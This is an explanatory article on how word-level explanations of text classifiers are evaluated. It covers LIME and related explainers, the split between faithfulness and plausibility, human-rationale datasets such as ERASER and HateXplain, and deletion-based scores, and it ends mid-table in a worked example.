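# Evaluating word-level explanations of text classifiers when no dataset marks the right words

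## What is a word-level explanation, and what could make it right or wrong?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories fixed in advance, such as spam and not spam, or positive and negative reviews. It learns from example texts that already carry the right category, or label. For a new text, it usually returns a probability for each label and picks the most probable one. The simplest classifiers add up a weight for each word, and anyone can inspect the weights. Neural networks contain millions or billions of internal numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them why the network labeled a particular review negative.

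A word-level explanation is a list of words from a text, each with a score for how much it influenced the classifier's decision on that text. The method that produces the list is called an explainer, and readers normally see the top-scoring words as highlights. *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) describes a review that opens by calling Steve Martin one of the funniest men alive and then pans his film. A neural network classified the review as positive. The highlighted words included "funniest" and "hilarious", which makes the mistake easy to understand, while "disappointment" was among the words that counted most strongly against the positive label.

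An explainer only approximates the classifier, so it can be wrong about the classifier just as the classifier can be wrong about a film. An obvious check is to have people mark the words that justify the label and compare their marks with the explanation. Most classification datasets contain no such marks, and even a match would need careful interpretation.

Suppose that a classifier of film reviews receives the text "Posted by Anna: the acting is superb" and labels it positive with probability 0.95. The explainer highlights "Anna", with a score of 0.25, and "superb", with a score of 0.15. A person looking for the words that justify the label would mark only "superb". (The review, the classifier and the numbers are all inventions, small enough to work through by hand.)

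### Where the scores come from

The best-known explainer is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. LIME needs no access to the inside of the classifier. It only has to send in texts and get probabilities back. The idea is that a classifier may be far too complicated to summarise as a whole and still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one text, so that a short linear formula can imitate it there. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out how the standard software does this:

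1. LIME makes shortened copies of the text, 5,000 by default. For each copy it draws at random how many of the distinct words to remove, and then which ones. One copy of the invented review might read "Posted the acting superb". A word that occurs several times disappears everywhere at once.
2. It sends every copy to the classifier and records the probability of the label that needs explaining.
3. It gives each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original.
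4. It fits a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the presence or absence of each word, and close copies count for more in the fit.
5. It reports the coefficients of that linear model as the scores of the words.

The weight in step 3 depends only on how many words are missing. If the text has $d$ distinct words and a copy lacks $s$ of them, its weight is

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-s/d})^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

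where $\nu$ sets how quickly distant copies stop mattering, with 0.25 as the default. For the seven words of the Anna review, a copy with one word missing has a weight of 0.96, a copy with three missing has 0.62, and a copy with six missing has 0.05.

For step 4, let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if copy $i$ still contains word $j$ and 0 if not, and let $y_i$ be the probability that the classifier gave to copy $i$. LIME chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

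$$\sum_i \pi_i\Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2 .$$

The last term, a penalty on large coefficients, has little effect when there are thousands of copies and a few dozen words. A cap on the number of words matters more to the reader. Ribeiro and colleagues first select a fixed number of useful words and then fit coefficients for those alone, which makes the linear model "sparse" and the explanation short. The LIME software uses ten words by default, according to its documentation. The software also has a variant for classifiers that use word order, which replaces each removed word with a placeholder and scores each position separately.

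The 0.25 beside "Anna" means roughly that, among shortened versions of the review, most of them close to the original, those that keep "Anna" get a probability of "positive" about 0.25 higher than comparable versions without it. A negative coefficient would mean that the word counts against the label.

LIME works as it should on very simple classifiers. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that if a classifier only checks whether one given word is present, LIME's coefficients approach 1 for that word and 0 for all others as the number of copies grows. But they also found no principled way to choose $\nu$, and the choice can matter a great deal. In one of their examples, the coefficient for "came" was negative with $\nu$ near 0.1 and positive above 0.2. LIME's explanations can also vary between runs because the copies are random. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*,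 ran LIME 100 times on the same newsgroup posts. The top three words for one post were the same every time, but the words selected for posts about Christianity and atheism could differ from run to run. Using more copies reduces this random variation but does not help with choosing $\nu$.

Two other kinds of explainer are common. Word omission scores each word by how much the probability of the predicted label drops when that word alone is removed. For a text $x$, a predicted label $\hat y$ and a word $w$, the score is $p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x \setminus w)$. Gradient methods apply to neural networks, which represent each word as a list of numbers, and measure how fast the output would change if those numbers changed slightly. To get one score per word, an explainer can take the overall size of these rates of change. It can also multiply each rate by the corresponding number and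 add up the products, as *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) describes.

These methods can score the same words differently. Mardaoui and Garreau use a toy classifier that answers 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything", and 0 otherwise. For a review with all three words, word omission gives every word a score of zero, because the classifier still answers 1 after any single word is removed. LIME removes several words together and gives all three a positive coefficient, with the largest for "food". Both calculations are correct, but word omission measures the effect of removing one word alone, while LIME measures what a word adds on average across many partial texts.

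Such disagreement is normal. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and argue that all of them rely on assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The methods are still in everyday use. For example, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) applies LIME and word omission to the decisions of a small language model with 0.8 billion parameters.

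### Two things a highlight may be supposed to tell

The name "Anna" has no bearing on whether the acting was good. Whether that makes the explanation bad depends on its purpose, which could be to show which words the classifier used or which words justify the label. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Highlights are more plausible the more closely they match the words that people regard as good reasons for the label.

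An explanation can be faithful but implausible. If Anna posted many of the reviews in the training data and liked almost every film, her name would predict the label. A classifier could then learn her name as a shortcut, which is a feature that goes with the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. If it did, an explainer that highlights "Anna" would correctly reveal a fault in the classifier.

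Real datasets contain many cases like the Anna example. In a standard collection of newsgroup posts, Poerner and colleagues found that 11 of the 13 occurrences of the surname "Kolstad" were in the electronics group. Their explainer marked the name as evidence for electronics, but the human annotator did not. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on the same collection to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of the test posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those texts were in the atheism class. When the researchers removed the message headers, the classifier relied on the names of prolific posters instead.

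A model's reasons for an answer can be very different from a person's. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage and then blanked out the questions. The model kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases, whereas guessing among the four options would match it only about a quarter of the time. An explanation that gave the question little weight would look absurd to a person, but it might well be accurate for this model.

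An explanation can also be plausible but unfaithful. An "explainer" that never consults the classifier and highlights any word it finds in a dictionary of praise would highlight only "superb" in the invented review, and people would approve. If the classifier had relied on "Anna", the highlight would hide what a developer needs to know. Jacovi and Goldberg give a more realistic example, a text generator that learns from explanations written by people and produces sensible-sounding reasons with no guarantee that they are the model's. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, for instance when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasons. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical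 issue, since an explanation can persuade people whether or not the model is right.

For most purposes of an explanation, such as finding shortcuts or deciding whether a prediction rests on relevant evidence, faithfulness has to come first. It is also harder to assess than plausibility. People can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but asking them whether it is faithful makes little sense, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, because anyone who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for faithfulness. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

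Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that defining a faithful explanation as one that "accurately reflects the model" leaves open what exactly the explanation claims about the model, which altered inputs bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. They show that three established criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The toy restaurant classifier shows how this can happen. It would have given the same answer without the word "food", but "food" alone would also have been enough to produce that answer, so whether the classifier "used" the word depends on the criterion. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explainer to be perfectly faithful on every input and would prefer researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness.

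### Scoring highlights against a person's marks

Where somebody has marked the justifying words, the usual comparison works on tokens, the units into which software splits a text (here, simply words). It consists of three numbers:

- Precision is the share of the highlighted words that the person also marked.
- Recall is the share of the person's marked words that the explainer highlighted.
- F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, and is high only if both are.

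In the invented review, the explainer highlights two words and the person marks one of them. Precision is 1/2 = 0.50, recall is 1/1 = 1.00, and F1 is (2 × 0.50 × 1.00)/1.50 = 0.67.

The result depends on how many words are highlighted. Explainers give each word a score, and someone has to turn these scores into a set of words. Shanklin and colleagues note that the most common way is to keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring words. If the explainer kept only its top word, "Anna", precision, recall and F1 would all drop to zero. If it kept three, for example by adding "acting", precision would be 0.33 and F1 0.50, even though the word scores hadn't changed. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of datasets with human marks, therefore also uses a measure that covers all possible cut-offs.

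A more serious difficulty is that a precision of 0.50 can occur even when the explainer's highlights are all correct. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, note that a mismatch may also arise because the classifier is inaccurate or reasons differently from people. The table shows the possibilities for the invented review, with "superb" as the word the person marked in every row.

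| Words the classifier relied on | Words the explainer highlights | F1 | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anna", "superb" | "Anna", "superb" | 0.67 | yes |
| "superb" | "Anna", "superb" | 0.67 | no |
| "Anna", "superb" | "superb" | 1.00 | no |
| "superb" | "superb" | 1.00 | yes |

Each value of F1 occurs once with a faithful explanation and once with an unfaithful one. DeYoung and colleagues therefore treat agreement with human marks as a measure of plausibility, which does not show that the model relied on those words. The explainer makes no mistake in the first row, and its F1 could rise only if someone fixed the classifier or the explainer stopped reporting "Anna".

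## Why do few datasets mark the words that justify a label, and what do those marks prove?

People first marked the words behind a label to train better classifiers, and only later to check explanations. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, asked annotators to highlight "rationales", the words and phrases in a film review that would tell someone to see or avoid the film. One of the researchers marked 1,800 reviews, with eight or nine rationales in a typical review. The team then made copies of each review with one rationale deleted, and trained the classifier to be less sure of the label for each copy than for the original. With 1,600 training reviews, this raised accuracy on new reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%.

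A rationale dataset is a classification dataset whose texts have a rationale as well as a label. *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) lists about forty from the literature up to 2023, although some of these contain marked sentences or written comments instead of marked words. More than a third are about sentiment, and seven of those use film reviews from IMDb. For most other tasks, developers will find only labels. Labels are enough for ordinary training, so anyone building a dataset must want the marks for another purpose and pay for them separately.

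### ERASER and HateXplain

DeYoung and colleagues built ERASER by converting seven existing datasets to a common format and adding some marks of their own. The last column of the table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between annotators on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Dataset | What the classifier decides | Average length in tokens | Agreement on rationales |
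|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome in a medical trial | 4,761 | not measured |
| BoolQ | the answer to a yes/no question about a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | whether a review is positive or negative | 774 | 0.71 |
| FEVER | whether a source text supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true | 303 | 0.73 |
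| CoS-E | which of five answers to a common-sense question is right | 28 | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 | 0.74 |

Only the film reviews, which go back to Zaidan's project, involve simply classifying a single text. Most of the other datasets mark whole sentences, which is of limited use for judging scores on individual words. The agreement figures for BoolQ, the film reviews and e-SNLI are also somewhat inflated, because DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own marks.

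*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) is closer to what is needed to test word-level explanations. Three crowd workers classified each of its 20,148 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab as hateful, offensive or normal. When the majority chose hateful or offensive, two or three workers highlighted the words that could justify that class, about 5.5 words per post. The researchers could not always get the original workers to do the highlighting, so some highlights may justify a label that somebody else chose. The 7,814 normal posts have no highlights.

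The published agreement for HateXplain is 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, another scale that corrects for chance. *Learning to Explain* (2026) lists this number as agreement on rationales, but it almost certainly describes the class labels. Mathew and colleagues report it before they discuss the highlighting, and they compare it with earlier hate speech datasets, at least one of which has no rationales. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, report 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the rationales. By their figures, people agree about as well on the words as on the class, but not very well on either. Two experts who annotated 7,000 Portuguese comments about politicians did better, with 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the rationales.

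### What makes the marking expensive

Zaidan and colleagues timed four annotators and found that highlighting roughly doubled the time per review for three of them, while the fourth took about four and a half times as long. Herrewijnen and colleagues report that it at most doubled the time in several later projects on sentiment and topic labels, and that annotators speed up with practice. The extra time is probably limited because anyone who labels a text has already noticed some reasons for the label and only has to write them down.

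A doubling is manageable for short, easy texts, but longer ones can be expensive to mark. DeYoung and colleagues paid people to mark all the evidence in some of their test texts. A film review took 5 minutes, which cost about 70 cents at $8.50 an hour. A BoolQ article took 21 minutes, far longer than they had expected. The medical articles needed medical professionals, who spent 31 minutes on each at an average cost of $13. The team had 125 of these articles marked, each by one annotator, so the table has no agreement figure for them. At that price, marking all 2,411 articles once would cost about $31,000, and checking agreement would require a second pass.

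Annotation projects also have to decide how much to mark. Zaidan's guidelines did not require annotators to go out of their way to mark everything, and Herrewijnen and colleagues found very few projects that ask for every relevant word. The original rationales cover 7.5% of the text in ERASER's validation set of film reviews, but annotators who looked for all the evidence marked 19.1%. If the original marks were a subset of the fuller ones, an explainer that highlighted exactly the fuller set would have a precision of about 7.5/19.1 = 0.39 against the original marks, even though annotators had marked every word it highlighted.

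It is also unclear where a reason begins and ends. In the invented review, one person might mark "superb" and another "the acting is superb". They have the same reason in mind but share only one word of four. Zaidan and colleagues therefore counted any overlap as agreement. Even so, one of the two students had marked only 42% of the other's rationales, while the other had marked 63% of the first one's. The percentages differ because one student marked twice as many rationales as the other.

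Negation causes a different problem. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who had "great expectations" of what turned out to be "not a great movie". Only the second "great" is part of a reason for the negative label, so a list of words without positions cannot represent the rationale. LIME's standard version removes every occurrence of a word at once, so it could not score the two separately.

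Some reasons for a label are not in any particular word. One of the negative examples in Zaidan's guidelines sums up a plot as "A woman in peril. A confrontation. An explosion. The end." and follows it with three yawns. The reviewer objects to how predictable the list is, not to any one item in it. Other passages can support either label. When a reviewer wrote that a film came together "even with its numerous flaws", one annotator marked the passage as a reason for a positive label and another marked part of it as a reason for a negative one. In HateXplain, a post is labeled normal because it contains nothing hateful, so an annotator has nothing to highlight.

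Finally, a text can contain several reasons for its label, each sufficient on its own. If Anna's review also called the script brilliant, a hurried annotator might mark only "superb". A classifier could just as sensibly rely on "brilliant", but a faithful explanation of its decision would then get an F1 of zero.

More careful instructions would remove some of this disagreement, but probably not all. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), four annotators marked relevant passages in texts from several datasets. Agreement was high on one dataset, moderate on two and generally low on the rest, although only three texts per dataset went to all four people. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite a study of legal documents in which some annotators marked a bare minimum and others reasoned more holistically. They also cite a study in which demographic groups systematically chose different words. Muscato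 and colleagues conclude that, for subjective tasks such as hate speech, researchers should keep the share of annotators who marked each word and stop looking for a single correct rationale.

### From a correct label to the right words

Suppose that someone solved all these problems and produced complete marks that everybody accepted. Using them to test whether an explanation is faithful would still require an argument like this one:

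1. The classifier gave the text the correct label.
2. The marked words are the right reasons for that label.
3. A classifier that gives the correct label does so for the right reasons.
4. So the classifier relied on the marked words.
5. A faithful explanation highlights the words that the classifier relied on.
6. So a faithful explanation highlights the marked words.

Researchers can make the first premise true by leaving out the texts that the classifier gets wrong. Good annotation is supposed to make the second true, and the fifth only defines faithfulness for highlights. The third is usually left unstated and is false as a general rule, because training rewards a classifier for correct labels, whichever words it uses to reach them. The newsgroup classifier, for example, relied on "Posting" and "Host".

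A classifier can learn a good deal from words that annotators leave unmarked. Zaidan and colleagues trained one classifier on reviews with all the rationales removed, and another on the rationales alone. Both did worse than a classifier trained on full reviews, and the one trained on rationales alone did worst.

Equally accurate classifiers can also seem to rely on different words. Muscato and colleagues compared several ways of training a network on HateXplain. They used the network's attention weights, internal numbers that control how strongly it draws on each word, as its explanation. Two of the classifiers had almost the same accuracy, 69.8% and 69.6%, but their explanations matched the human marks with F1 scores of 0.41 and 0.65. Mathew and colleagues found that LIME highlighted different words for each of several classifiers that correctly labeled the same post as hate speech. For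 another network, LIME highlighted several of the words that people had marked, but the network chose the wrong class.

Neither comparison proves which words the classifiers used, because attention weights and LIME can both be unfaithful. But both comparisons give some reason to doubt the argument. If accurate classifiers shared people's reasons and the explanations were faithful, the explanations should have been much more alike.

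A weaker version of the third premise is easier to defend. A classifier that stays accurate on texts from many sources is less likely to depend on a shortcut such as a prolific poster's name, which rarely helps predict the label in texts from other sources. Such a classifier could still rely on different words from the ones the annotator marked, such as "brilliant" instead of "superb".

### Do the marked words preserve a classifier's prediction?

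Step 4 is a claim about the classifier, and researchers can test it without an explainer by showing the classifier only the marked words. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) did this with six datasets. In three, the classifier labels a single text: the film reviews from Zaidan's project, short review snippets from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), and comments by Wikipedia editors that may contain personal attacks (WikiAttack). The other three were MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI. Only 1,049 of the 115,859 Wikipedia comments had marked words.

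The researchers trained four kinds of classifier on full texts. Two were simple methods, logistic regression and random forests. The other two were neural networks: an older type called an LSTM, and RoBERTa, a much larger network already trained on a great deal of general text. They then made two versions of each test text, one with only the marked words and one with everything else. If the marked words are enough for the prediction, its probability should stay about the same in the first version, which gives a high score for "sufficiency". If the prediction needs the marked words, its probability should drop sharply in the second, which gives a high score for "comprehensiveness". Both scores run from 0 to 1.

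For RoBERTa, the most accurate of the four models, sufficiency was 0.77 on e-SNLI and 0.85 on MultiRC, meaning that the predicted label's probability fell by an average of 0.23 and 0.15 when only the marked words were kept. Comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5 across the six datasets, so a good part of the probability usually remained after all the marked words were removed.

The marked words also had lower sufficiency for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests on five of the six datasets. This gap comes mostly from how sufficiency is scaled, so it is weak evidence that better classifiers depend less on human reasons. A classifier whose probabilities hardly change with its input scores well on sufficiency even when given an empty text. When Carton and colleagues rescaled the scores to account for this, the weaker classifiers lost most of their advantage.

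Their individual examples show how differently a low score can arise:

- In a FEVER example about the release date of an album, the annotator's marks left out the album's title. Sufficiency was 0.005, and the annotator was at fault.
- A Wikipedia comment contained two insults and the annotator marked one. Deleting it changed almost nothing, because the other was still there, and comprehensiveness was 0.001.
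- In an e-SNLI pair, a man "sits" on a couch in one sentence and is "laying" on it in the other. The annotator marked those two words, which do express the contradiction, but sufficiency was 0.002. Carton and colleagues blame the classifier, which had not learned the expected rule.

High scores can mislead as well. A friendly Wikipedia comment with no marked words got a sufficiency score of 0.97, because the classifier predicted "no attack" even for empty text.

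A fall in probability does not always produce a wrong label, so Carton and colleagues also measured accuracy. When RoBERTa was given only the marked words, its accuracy fell on e-SNLI and SST but rose on MultiRC, presumably because distracting sentences had been removed. They then trained a new RoBERTa classifier on only the marked words, which helped on four of the six datasets, substantially so on e-SNLI. Part of the original loss on e-SNLI must therefore have come from giving the classifier fragments unlike its training data, rather than from missing evidence. On four datasets, at least one of the two classifiers given only marked words was more accurate than the classifier given the full text.

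The marked words often contain much of the information a classifier needs for the label. On the accuracy test, they did well for the film reviews, FEVER and MultiRC, had mixed results for e-SNLI, and did poorly for SST and WikiAttack. This supports the second premise for some datasets. It gives much less support to step 4, because a classifier that could work from the marked words may have been using other words.

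Carton and colleagues also removed a growing share of the marked words at random. In the three single-text datasets, sufficiency declined slowly while comprehensiveness dropped quickly, the pattern they expected where many of the marked words are enough on their own. In MultiRC and e-SNLI, the marked words depended more on one another. So for ordinary text classification, even complete marks would not show which of several good reasons the classifier had used. Carton and colleagues conclude that researchers should not simply treat human rationales as a gold standard.

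Later work with newer networks supports the same conclusion. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, measured sufficiency for four networks of similar size on six datasets, including SST, HateXplain and e-SNLI. When they reduced the texts to the marked words, BERT, a network from 2018, tended to give the correct label a lower probability, while its successor ModernBERT tended to give it a higher one. Both networks received the same texts and marks, so the difference must come from how they use them. Kamp and colleagues also found that training a classifier with rationales that had good sufficiency scores did not reliably improve it.

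### Plausibility as a goal of its own

A defender of human marks can concede that the marks don't establish faithfulness and still argue that plausible explanations are worth having. In *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022) want large benchmarks to include rationales and test whether classifiers can reproduce them. They argue that giving a good explanation is harder than picking the label, so a classifier that does both has probably learned the task and not just a shortcut. They also expect a nonsensical explanation to alert users that a prediction may be wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that, for people without technical knowledge, a human-friendly explanation may matter much more than a faithful one.

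The reply is convincing for systems that must supply evidence. If a fact-checking system cites a sentence to refute a claim, a reader can check that sentence whether or not the system used it to reach its verdict. The reply is less convincing for LIME and other explainers of finished classifiers, because a strange highlight can warn the user only if the explainer faithfully shows which words the classifier used. If the classifier relied on "Anna", an explainer that highlights "superb" instead gets a better score but gives the user no warning.

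Plausibility and faithfulness can also conflict in practice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares three types of highlight. The type that shows how passages of text interact did best on most measures, but it had a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with human marks. A developer who picked explainers by their agreement with people could end up with less faithful ones.

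Human marks are still popular. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications that propose automatic ways to evaluate explanations of models for text, images and other data. The most common approach, found in 119 publications, compares explanations with a known answer, which might come from human annotators or from artificial data. Dembinsky and colleagues agree that the human version tends to measure plausibility, since they see no reason to assume that a model's reasons match a person's. They call faithfulness the most critical quality of an explanation when trustworthiness is at stake. The second most common approach, found in 75 publications, needs no marks. Researchers delete or alter the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest or lowest, and measure how much the prediction changes.

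## Can deleting words show whether the classifier used them?

Deletion tests rest on the idea that if a classifier relied on a word, its prediction should change when the word disappears. DeYoung and colleagues proposed the two standard scores along with ERASER. Let $x$ be the text, $\hat y$ the label that the classifier predicts for it, and $r$ the highlighted words. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x \setminus r)$$

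$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the classifier's confidence when the highlighted words are deleted, and a large fall is good. Sufficiency is the fall when only those words are kept, so a small fall is good. A negative value on either score means that the classifier became more confident with less text. Carton and colleagues reversed the sufficiency scale, so a high score is good in their results.

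### Why the better reason gets the worse score

For the invented review, suppose that the classifier gives these probabilities of "positive" to the shortened texts. The full review gets 0.95.

| Highlight | Probability without it | Probability of it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer: "Anna", "superb" | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Person: "superb" | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

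The explainer does better on both scores, although the person gave the better reason for calling the review positive. The classifier had learned to use Anna's name as a shortcut, so a highlight without the name leaves out much of what drove the prediction. Such a highlight should score worse, because deletion scores measure how much words affect the classifier, not whether they are good reasons.

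The comparison slightly favors the explainer, which marked two words while the person marked one, because longer highlights have an advantage in both tests. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which an explainer that returns the whole text always passes a deletion test of sufficiency because nothing is left to delete. Researchers therefore compare highlights of equal length. If removing "Anna" alone leaves a probability of 0.70, its comprehensiveness is 0.25, which is still higher than that of "superb".

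Another way to handle length is to try many lengths and average. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, does this by removing words in order of their scores. If $r_{1:i}$ stands for the $i$ highest-scoring words of a text with $N$ words, then

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x \setminus r_{1:i})\big].$$

In the Anna review, removing "Anna" and then "superb" gives a fall of 0.25 after the first word and 0.50 after both, an average of 0.375. The opposite order gives 0.15 and 0.50, an average of 0.325. An explainer therefore scores higher if it puts the more influential word first. A matching version of sufficiency removes the lowest-scoring words first and should stay low. DeYoung and colleagues measure the fall at the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words to make scores comparable between datasets whose texts differ greatly in length.

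Comprehensiveness scores mean little without a random ranking for comparison. On film reviews, the average was 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for a gradient method, 0.129 for attention weights and 0.058 for a random ranking. The three explainers ranked in the opposite order on agreement with human marks.

### Deletion produces texts that nobody writes

Without its two highlighted words, Anna's review reads "Posted by: the acting is". The classifier was probably never trained on a review like that, so its probability of 0.45 might reflect the missing evidence or an arbitrary response to a strange input.

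Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that this common objection needs a better justification. For a single trained classifier, the cause of a change in output is clear, because only the text changed. But people expect highlighted words to reflect what the classifier learned from data. Suppose a network learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and the test replaces each word with a placeholder. Every score then depends on how the network responds to a placeholder alone, which never occurred in training. That response comes largely from arbitrary factors such as the network's random initial weights.

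In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues showed how far such responses can distort the scores. They trained a second network to recognise whether an input to a film review classifier was a full review, only the highlighted words, or only the remainder. The system passed full reviews to the original classifier. It set the probability of the predicted label to 1 for highlighted words alone and to 0 for remainders.

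This raised the comprehensiveness of attention highlights from 0.18 to 0.89, while the predictions and highlights for full reviews stayed essentially the same. With the trick, randomly chosen highlights scored 0.65, compared with 0.38 for LIME without it. Ordinary classifiers don't contain this trick, but the experiment shows that a classifier's deletion scores can depend mostly on how it behaves on texts that never occur in practice.

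One remedy is to train a new classifier on the shortened texts, so that the test texts resemble those it was trained on. In ROAR ("remove and retrain"), researchers delete an explainer's top-ranked words from both the training and the test texts, then train a classifier on the shortened training texts. If it does worse than a classifier trained after random deletions, the explainer found informative words. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) adapts this method to text by masking words in stages and retraining at each stage. The computation required limits the method's use, especially for large language models and slow explainers.

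Retraining also means testing a different classifier. A new classifier that has never seen "Anna" or "superb" might learn to use "Posted" or some other clue, so its accuracy would show how much information remains in the dataset, not which words the first classifier used. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, add that the procedure leaks the correct label. This can happen because the label influences which words are deleted, so the gaps become a clue to the label.

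A better remedy is to train the classifier on texts with missing words before testing it. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training text, with most of its words hidden at random and the label unchanged. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, and the classifiers handled missing words much better. Comprehensiveness scores were mostly lower for these classifiers. For LIME on BoolQ, for example, the score fell from 52 to 36 on a scale of 100.

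Hase and colleagues take this as evidence that unfamiliar inputs had distorted the original scores. That is probably part of the explanation, but training on fragments may also have taught the classifier to predict from fewer clues. Some of the fall would then reflect a real change in how the classifier works.

Madsen and colleagues use a similar method with RoBERTa on 16 datasets. They leave half of each training batch intact and mask anywhere from 0 to 100% of the words in the other half. Before scoring an explanation, they run a statistical test for whether the network's internal activity on the masked texts looks unusual. Failing this test is a useful warning, but passing it does not prove that the texts are familiar to the network. The main limitation is that a developer has to choose this kind of training in advance, because applying it to a finished classifier would alter the classifier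 being examined.

*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) computes "soft" scores by randomly blanking out some of the numbers that represent each word, instead of removing whole words. Important words lose more of their numbers in the comprehensiveness test and fewer in the sufficiency test. Dhaini and colleagues cite evidence that this measures faithfulness more accurately. Muscato and colleagues report both hard and soft scores. Ordinary classifiers aren't trained on partly blanked-out words either, so soft scores should reduce the problem but not remove it.

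### Redundant words hide each other's effect

If Anna had also called the script brilliant, deleting only "superb" or only "brilliant" might barely change the classifier's output, as with the two insults in the Wikipedia comment. Each word would then have a comprehensiveness near zero even if the classifier used both.

For the toy restaurant classifier and the review with "food", "about" and "everything", a highlight on "food" alone scores 0 on both comprehensiveness, where 0 is the worst possible score, and sufficiency, where 0 is the best. This is because the classifier gives the same answer when "food" is the only word left and when "food" is deleted. Adding "about" to the highlight raises comprehensiveness to 1.

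Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to an ambiguity in what a highlight means. It can mean that the prediction depends on the highlighted words, or that those words are enough to support it. They sort eight established criteria into three groups: tests of dependence, tests of support, and checks that the size of each word's score matches the size of the change in the prediction. They argue that the purpose of the explanation must determine which claim matters. A developer who wants to know whether deleting names would change the classifier's behaviour needs a test of dependence, while support matters more to someone who wants a short extract that leads to the same decision.

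Deleting words in groups helps with redundancy, and so does recalculating the scores after each deletion. Madsen and colleagues mask a share of the top words, run the explainer again on what remains, and repeat until no words are left. Once "superb" is masked, "brilliant" can rise in the ranking and be masked next. This is a fairer test of the explainer, but it no longer tests the original list of words that a user saw, because the ranking changes at every step.

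### Scores from different classifiers have different limits

Researchers often use deletion scores to argue that one classifier is easier to explain than another. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) identifies eleven studies in leading venues that make this comparison and shows why it can fail even with perfect explanations.

Take two models that add up weights for four words. The first has the weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both output 1 when all four words are present, and the weights are the true explanation of each model. Removing the words from most to least important produces these total falls:

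| Model | After 1 word | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
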